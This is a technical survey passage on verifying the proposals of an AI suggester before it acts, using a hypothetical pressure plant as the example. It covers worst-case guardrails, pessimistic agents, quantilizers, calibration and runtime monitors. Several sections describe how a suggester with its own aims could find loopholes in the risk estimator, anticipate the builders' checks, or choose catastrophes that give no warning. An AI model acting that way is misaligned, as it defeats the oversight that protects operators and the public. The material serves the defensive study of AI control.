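In a separate test, the agent picked arms at random and explosions did not end the game. When α was large, the worst-case estimate was at or above the true chance of an explosion far more often than the theory guarantees. But this high success rate came from the safer arms. For arms with a 50 percent chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. Builders who check only how often the bound holds overall could therefore choose an α that fails on the actions most likely to cause harm, which a suggester looking for high rewards would tend to propose.

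The setting favoured the method because the true theory was always on the list, with a known prior weight of 1 in 1,024. For 95 percent confidence, α would have to be below about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail is very cautious. The experiment supports the theorem but gives little reason to think that a guardrail with a moderate α is better than ordinary averaging.

### Harm that goes unrecorded

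The guardrail learns about harm from records, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in the meaning of "harm". In the true theory, harm means that someone has actually come to harm, while in the rival theory it means that the records show harm. As long as the recording system works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If the system fails, the observations match the rival theory, and the true theory may lose most of its weight.

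At the plant, for example, an action might crack the vessel and also disable the leak sensor. The log would show no leak, and updating on that log would raise the probability the guardrail assigns to such actions being safe.

The worst-case rule gives some protection before the first failure. If α is low enough, the set probably contains both theories until then. If tampering with the records is also a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can reject the first action that would tamper with them. After an undetected failure, the observations no longer come from the true theory, so the guarantee no longer applies.

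Nobody can calculate the exact weights of a large set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them and using a search procedure to find the most worrying plausible theory. Another open problem they list is how to make sure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If the search misses the most worrying theory for some actions, those actions will look safest, and an agent searching for actions that will be approved will tend to find them. A formal proof covering every theory in the set would close this loophole, but it would also have to show that no other theory belongs in the set, which means putting limits on the weights.

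### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that itself reasons about the worst case. The agent adds world-models to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set covers a fraction β of its total belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β at 0.95, it ignores the least plausible models, which together hold roughly 5 percent of its belief.

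The agent also has a mentor, which could be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent's worst case, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any unprecedented event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The builders don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

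The proof uses the same device as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For every event *E*, the agent's list includes a twin of the true world in which everything is the same until *E* happens and the reward is zero for ever afterwards. Until then, no observation can separate the twin from the truth, so it keeps a fixed share of the truth's weight. If the agent considers the twin plausible, it gives causing *E* a worst-case value of zero, and either chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection fails is at most

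$$\frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w}$$

where *w* is the prior weight of the true world and *c*_E is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. If *w* is one in a thousand and *c*_E is one in a hundred, β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep this probability below 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the builders could raise *w* by letting the mentor act for a long time first. That helps against theories that make different predictions about what the mentor does, but the twins survive it.

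An agent this pessimistic treats good and bad novelties alike. Running the plant above its previous maximum pressure is an unprecedented event, so the agent would probably let the mentor try it first. The risk then falls on the mentor, who may know no more about the vessel than the agent does. The agent can still do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

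According to Cohen and Hutter, some earlier worst-case methods allow for errors in the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but need those probabilities to be approximately known everywhere. To learn them, an agent would have to enter the failure states it should avoid. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't have this problem, but building it would take far too much computing power unless its models were very simple.

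### Whether the worst case ignores too much

A Bayesian might object that these rules throw away information. Suppose one theory about the plant has a weight of only 1 in 10,000, and under it the new settings have a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. In an average, this theory adds one in a million to the risk, far too little to matter. But with α at 0.00005, it belongs to the set of plausible theories and blocks the action. A theory just below the cut-off has no influence. If the weights are right, the plant loses an expected 0.0005 every time such a theory blocks an improvement.

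With tens of thousands of theories, each action may be blocked by at least one of them. Gaskett (2003), whose experiments Cohen and Hutter cite, found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep a guardrail from greatly overestimating harm.

The reply is that the builders don't trust the weights. Averaging leads to the better choice if the weight of 1 in 10,000 is right, but if it should be 1 in 10, the new settings have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the fallback is better. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice with either weight. It also doesn't have to stop all action, because the agent can still use the fallback or ask the mentor. Comparing the options within each theory removes objections that apply equally to both options, such as the flood.

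Evidence can remove other objections. Under the theory with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, each run on a faithful test rig has a 99 percent chance of being clean. If catastrophe is very unlikely under the leading theories, about 70 clean runs will halve this theory's weight and push it below the cut-off. Those runs won't rule out a theory that predicts catastrophe only at an untested pressure, which seems right if the agent plans to use that pressure.

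Worst-case rules suit rare, irreversible actions better than routine ones. If the plant can recover from a bad adjustment, its operators can learn from the result and correct the weights, but they may not get that chance after a vessel bursts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs that combine a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it has the same difficulty as a proof under a prior.

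They want the model to cover both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. For people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict in detail, they suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier would then check that the specification holds for each one. They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide, from a black-box simulator to models that experts have fully audited and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. At the top of the scale, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no world model is needed.

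Where the model might still be wrong, they suggest reducing the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the system provably meets its specification under the model, then it does so in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

over *n* steps. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, this is about 90 percent for 100 steps. The formula safely treats every error in the model as a failure. But the builders must get ε from somewhere, and for a single use of the plant's new settings it would have to be below about 1 in 2,000.

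Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model, so good models must be possible. This argument is less convincing for accidents, since an agent can burst a vessel without understanding how vessels burst. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says they remain hard to build.

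An AI system might supply the theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would generate causal theories to explain its observations and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Its designers want it to have no goals of its own, which would remove one reason to leave out an inconvenient theory, though it could still miss the true theory by mistake.

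Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme on guaranteed safety. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped plans to develop specialized AI because general models were improving faster than expected, and had put more effort into the mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists theory projects whose goals include new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty. It also lists imprecise probability among the researchers' areas of expertise.

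*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out the programme's current plan. The plan aims to create a common modelling language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and to extend verification from deterministic models to probabilistic and then imprecise ones. One kind of specification it describes is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to the comparison in the target theorem. Ammann suggests that for some scientific models, where the causes are uncertain, the verifier may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

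These are mostly goals for now, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also wants running systems to check whether new observations fit the model, so that people can investigate if they don't. At the plant, such a check could reveal that pressure surges are more common than the model predicts, but it couldn't distinguish between two theories whose predictions differ only at pressures the plant has never reached.

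## Limiting and checking what the suggester may choose

Requiring a proof under every plausible theory changes how the agent uses its prior. The builders can also leave the prior alone and limit how far the suggester's choices depart from the actions used in testing. If the suggester can choose only the kinds of action that the test covered, and not much more often than they appeared in the test, we can still learn something about its proposals from the test results.

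### The factor-k rule

Let *D*(*a*) be the share of the test that consisted of action *a*, and let *S*(*a*) be the share of the suggester's proposals. Let *h*(*a*) be the true chance that *a* ends in catastrophe. Suppose that *S*(*a*) is at most *k* times *D*(*a*) for every action. Then

$$\sum_a S(a)\,h(a) \le k \sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The left side is the rate of catastrophe among the proposals, and the sum on the right is the rate in the test. The argument needs only that *h*(*a*) is never negative. It doesn't use the prior, so it holds however wrong the prior is.

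Counting the suggester's proposals is an adequate check only if an action is equally dangerous whenever the agent takes it. A suggester that knows more than the builders could propose an ordinary action at the worst possible moment, such as raising the pressure just after a relief valve has jammed, and the count wouldn't reveal this. The builders can limit this risk by having a simple program draw *k* actions at random from the tested distribution each time and letting the suggester pick one of them. The suggester can then pick a catastrophic action only if the draw contains one. Whatever the suggester knows, the chance of that is at most *k* times the rate of catastrophic actions in the test.

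The suggester in the earlier example could tell which 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, and the break-even probability was 2 percent. If it has to pick from five random actions, it can find a harmful one only 4.9 percent of the time. With two random actions, this falls to 1.99 percent, just below break-even. However, the same limit also leaves a well-meaning suggester with only two actions to choose from.

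The builders also have to count the occasions on which the suggester proposes nothing. If it can do so without penalty, it can wait until a harmful action appears in the draw, so that all its proposals are harmful even if *k* is 1. Proofs are hard to find, so the builders can't require one every time, but they can multiply *k* by 20 if the suggester makes a proposal on only one occasion in 20.

### Quantilizers

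Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a limit of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so this is the factor-*k* rule with *k* = 1/*q*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Taylor shows that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

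Taylor also shows that a quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible under this limit. No action may have a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, so the best an agent can do is give the highest-ranked actions the maximum probability allowed until the probabilities add up to one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem for cases where the stated utility leaves something out. Let *L* be the average loss that the stated utility misses in the base distribution. If the stated utility never underrates an action, then

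$$\text{true expected utility} \ge \text{stated expected utility} - \frac{L}{q}$$

The condition matters because hidden benefits can cancel hidden losses in the average. If the stated utility can underrate an action by as much as *c*, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*. Suppose the prior underrates 99 percent of the tested actions by 0.0001 and overrates the other 1 percent by 0.0099. Its average error is zero, so it would pass a test that compared average predicted utility with average realized utility. But if the overrated actions are also the top-ranked 1 percent, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose only from them. The builders therefore need to count the catastrophes in the test separately, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them.

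Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. In the plant, utilities lie between 0 and 1, so full optimization can lose at most 1, which is as much as the catastrophe loses.

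Penalizing unusual actions does not reliably keep *k* small. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent with such a penalty still tends to settle on one action and take it every time. If the test covered 10,000 equally common actions, that action is now 10,000 times as common as it was in the test, so *k* is 10,000.

The limit also weakens when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a vessel cracks only if a high-pressure run is followed by sudden cooling, and each makes up 1 percent of the tested actions. Independent draws from the test would produce the pair about once in 10,000 tries. An agent with a *k* of 100 on each decision could produce it every time, making the crack 100², or 10,000, times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to long sequences of decisions, but assumes a form of independence between costs that rules out cases like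 this one.

### What the limit costs

To show that the suggester's catastrophe rate is below the break-even probability, the builders have to show that the rate in the tested distribution is *k* times lower still. By the rule of three, this takes

$$\frac{3k}{\text{break-even probability}}$$

trials without a catastrophe. The table uses the plant's break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. The last column assumes that the advantages of the tested actions follow a bell curve and that the prior ranks them correctly.

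| *k* | Actions used | Trials needed without a catastrophe | Average advantage over a typical tested action, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of them | 6,000 | 0 |
| 10 | top 10% | 60,000 | 1.75 |
| 100 | top 1% | 600,000 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | top 0.1% | 6,000,000 | 3.37 |

Raising *k* from 10 to 100 increases the average advantage by about half but requires ten times as many trials. The larger advantage also raises the break-even probability, but only in proportion, so it offsets little of the extra testing. At one trial a day, 600,000 trials would take over 1,600 years. Unless the builders have a fast and accurate simulator, they can't give the suggester much freedom on this basis alone.

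If the tested distribution contains bad actions, a high *k* can concentrate them. Suppose the builders base the distribution on the settings that experienced operators choose, and 1 in 10,000 of those would end in catastrophe. With a *k* of 1, the risk is a fifth of the break-even probability. With a *k* of 100, it could be 1 percent, or 20 times break-even, if the catastrophic settings all fell in the top 1 percent. The builders can remove only the bad settings they recognize. The agent also can't choose an action missing from the distribution, so it can't use the method to run the plant at a pressure that nobody has tested.

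Carey's experiments suggest that the gains can be modest even when the limit works. Carey set up three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted, and trained quantilizers on the best-scoring shares of human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel far and stay upright, but the stated reward was for leaning forward, and the agent that fully optimized it fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theorem's conditions.

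### Calibration on many subsets at once

The factor-*k* rule is pessimistic because it accounts for a suggester that finds every flaw in the tested distribution. The builders could give the suggester more freedom if they also checked the prior on the groups of actions it is likely to favour.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a way to do this for many groups at once. They were concerned with discrimination. A bank might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which could be correct on average and still be wrong about the members who would repay. Their remedy, *multicalibration*, starts with a collection of subsets, which may overlap. Within each subset, among the cases given any particular probability, the average true probability must be within a tolerance α of the stated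 one. (The formal definition allows a small share of exceptions.)

The prior in the earlier example was calibrated overall but hid one dangerous action in every hundred. It fails multicalibration if the collection includes a subset that picks out the dangerous actions and the tolerance is small enough.

The algorithm looks for a subset and a stated probability where the average is off by more than the tolerance, moves those predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no more errors. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process has to end. The number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

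$$\frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

where |*C*| is the number of subsets and γ is the share of all cases in the smallest one. Adding subsets costs little data. If each subset is a combination of four out of 100 yes-or-no features of an action, there are about 63 million of them, and checking them all takes only about four times as much data as checking 63. Small subsets are expensive, though. A subset ten times smaller takes about 32 times as much data, and a selective suggester draws its proposals from a very small subset.

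*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the data needed grows as the tolerance ε shrinks, with error averaged over all the predictions. Apart from logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ samples when the number of subsets grows as ε shrinks, while ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁷ on the same measure. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about 4 times as much data for ordinary calibration, 8 times for the best multicalibration method and 128 times for the original one. The 1/ε³ lower limit applies even to predictors that use randomness. If the number of subsets stays fixed, about 1/ε² samples are enough.

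At a tolerance of 0.0005, these formulas give 4 million samples for ordinary calibration and 8 billion for multicalibration, leaving out constants. Rare events can need much less data, as the 6,000 trials for the plant's break-even probability show. It isn't clear how much more data multicalibration would need than ordinary calibration for such events. The 2026 measure also weights the error in each subset by the subset's size, so errors in small subsets have little effect on it. If the suggester chooses one in every 10,000 actions and the prior is completely wrong about all the chosen ones, the measured error is only 0.0001.

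Multicalibration protects only against selection rules in the chosen collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to demand accuracy only on subsets that someone could identify efficiently from the data. But a suggester with more computing power than the builders may recognize patterns that no subset in their collection captures. If it also has data that the prior doesn't use, such as readings from an extra sensor, no collection based on the prior's data will cover its choices. A larger collection helps with the gap in computing power, but the running time of the general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of subsets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster method for a given collection would also solve a learning problem that researchers believe is hard in general.

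### Calibration for a set of decision rules

A suggester that chooses only on the basis of the prior's own probabilities is easier to cover. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* defines *decision calibration* for a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules. For every loss function ℓ and rule δ in those sets, it requires

$$E[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta)] = E[\ell(Y, \delta)]$$

where *Y* is the real outcome and *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities. In the terms used here, the actions that a rule picks must deliver, on average, the utility that the prior gives them. The data needed to check this grows polynomially with the number of actions, the number of possible outcomes and 1/ε. Full calibration over many outcomes can need exponentially more.

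In one experiment, a neural network gave probabilities for seven skin conditions, and a simulated hospital used them to decide whether to treat each patient. The network was about 90 percent accurate, but the hospital's actual losses were generally much larger than the predictions implied. After the network was recalibrated for decisions, predicted and actual losses nearly matched. The original network resembles a prior that supports a proof of a large margin when real outcomes fall short of it.

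*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that, for a single yes-or-no event, decision calibration over a standard set of simple losses is equivalent to ordinary calibration. The method therefore adds nothing when the prior gives only the probability of catastrophe, but it could help with a prior that distinguishes many outcomes, such as leaks, minor faults and bursts.

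Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, consider losses that depend on outcomes in complicated ways. They describe each outcome by *m* numbers, enough to express every loss as a weighted sum. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, checking decision calibration needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √*m*, and *m* can be enormous. They remove this dependence by having the decision maker choose at random, with probabilities proportional to

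$$e^{-\beta \times \text{predicted loss}}$$

A small change in a prediction then changes the choice only slightly. With a β of 4,600, an action that looks better by 0.0005 is about ten times as likely to be chosen as the alternative. Like a quantilizer, this agent gives up some expected utility to be easier to check.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the *calibration decision loss*, a measure that covers every possible rule. It is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by acting on the predictions as if they were calibrated. However, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* reports that no finite sample is enough to estimate it. When predictions can take any value, nearly every case has its own prediction, so some rule will single out exactly the cases that happened to go badly. Nobody can tell from the data whether those cases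 went badly by chance or because the predictions were wrong.

The same paper shows that the data needed depends on the VC dimension of the permitted rules, which is roughly the largest number of cases that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Even rules that respond smoothly to the prediction are too varied to check. Rules can be checked if they only move in one direction as the prediction rises, or if they cross any given threshold a limited number of times. The builders should therefore restrict the suggester to a simple kind of rule before testing.

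### Treating the proposal as evidence

The builders could also count the fact that the suggester proposed an action as evidence about the action. The target theorem would become

$$EU(o, a \mid a \text{ proposed}) \ge EU(o, \mathrm{fallback}(o) \mid a \text{ proposed})$$

Both sides include the proposal because it may also tell the builders something about the state of the plant, and so about the fallback.

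For minor faults, the builders can measure how much a proposal changes the odds of a fault. If a fault follows 1 percent of the tested actions and 3 percent of the proposed ones, a proposal about triples the odds. A tripling would be acceptable for catastrophes, since a single use of the plant's new settings can tolerate an increase by a factor of 500. But a suggester that is careless about minor faults may be careful about catastrophes, or the reverse, so the builders can't assume that the same factor applies to both.

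Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the suggester is trying to cause a catastrophe and can find a setting that would do it. If such a suggester makes proposals as often as a harmless one, the proposed action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which is twice the break-even probability. Making the prior more accurate about the plant wouldn't change this. The engineer would have to be more than 99.95 percent sure that the suggester is not of this kind, but the verifier was meant to let her use a suggester she doesn't fully trust.

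It is hard for builders to get a better estimate for a suggester more capable than they are, because its choices depend on which harmful actions it can recognize. If the builders knew which ones, they could include that information in the prior. A capable suggester may also anticipate how the builders model it. For example, if they distrust proposals with unusually large margins, it can offer proposals with smaller margins.

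Choosing from a random draw avoids most of this difficulty, because the limit comes from the draw and not from a theory about the suggester. The draw also makes worst-case reasoning more usable. If, under one plausible theory, a suggester with a free choice always picks the most harmful action, that theory will block every proposal. If the same suggester must choose from *k* random actions, the chance of catastrophe is at most *k* times the rate in the tested distribution, so the action may still pass.

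### Comparing predictions with observations during the action

Some errors in the prior show up only after the agent starts to act. The agent can compare the prior's predictions with what it observes and return to the fallback when the two diverge.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a system of this kind for robots. It combines an ordinary policy that does the task, a safe policy that can take over, and a learned world model that estimates how safe each predicted state is. At every step the system does the following:

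1. It compares the state that the model predicted with the state that the cameras and other sensors now indicate. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. It uses past errors to set a radius for how wrong the next prediction might be.
3. It searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the state with the worst safety estimate.
4. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over.

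The system starts with the largest radius it allows and becomes less cautious if the model proves accurate. To set the radius, it aims for a fixed share of errors to fall outside it. Let α be that share, and let *err* be 1 if the latest error was outside the radius and 0 otherwise. After each step, the share that the system uses to calculate the next radius changes by

$$\lambda(\alpha - err)$$

Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. An error outside the radius lowers the working share by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and an error inside it raises the share by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. Without the upper limit on the radius, the actual share of errors outside it after *T* steps is guaranteed to be within 17/*T* of the target, even if conditions keep changing. The gap is at most 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The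 guarantee covers how often errors fall outside the radius and doesn't limit how often the robot does harm.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose sharply, and the new system steered the car away from an obstacle in time. With the existing safety systems that Cao and Bansal tested, the car hit the obstacle. One of those systems treated disagreement among several predictors as a warning sign, but the predictors kept agreeing in the slippery area because they were all wrong in the same way. People who build several priors from the same data should therefore not treat agreement among them as evidence of calibration.

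In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal introduced mismatches between the model and its observations, the new system completed the task most often. The system based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it often stalled before finishing. Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images reached the model late, the new system rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other systems.

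Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem for the complete system also assumes that the robot's movements during deployment resemble those in the calibration data. That assumption may fail once the safe policy intervenes, because the calibration data may contain no such interventions.

At the plant, the agent could raise the pressure in small steps, compare the strain on the vessel with the prior's prediction after each step, and return to the old settings if the gap exceeded a preset limit. If this stopped nine out of ten catastrophes, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. A suggester with aims of its own would have reason to look for actions that cause the remaining tenth, which give no usable warning. The builders would also need to check that returning to the old settings partway through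 is still safe, because the target theorem compares the two options only at the start.

None of this helps if the first error is irreversible. A brittle vessel may burst even though every earlier reading was within the range the prior predicted, so the agent detects the error only after the vessel has burst. For such an action, the builders have to rely on evidence they gathered beforehand.
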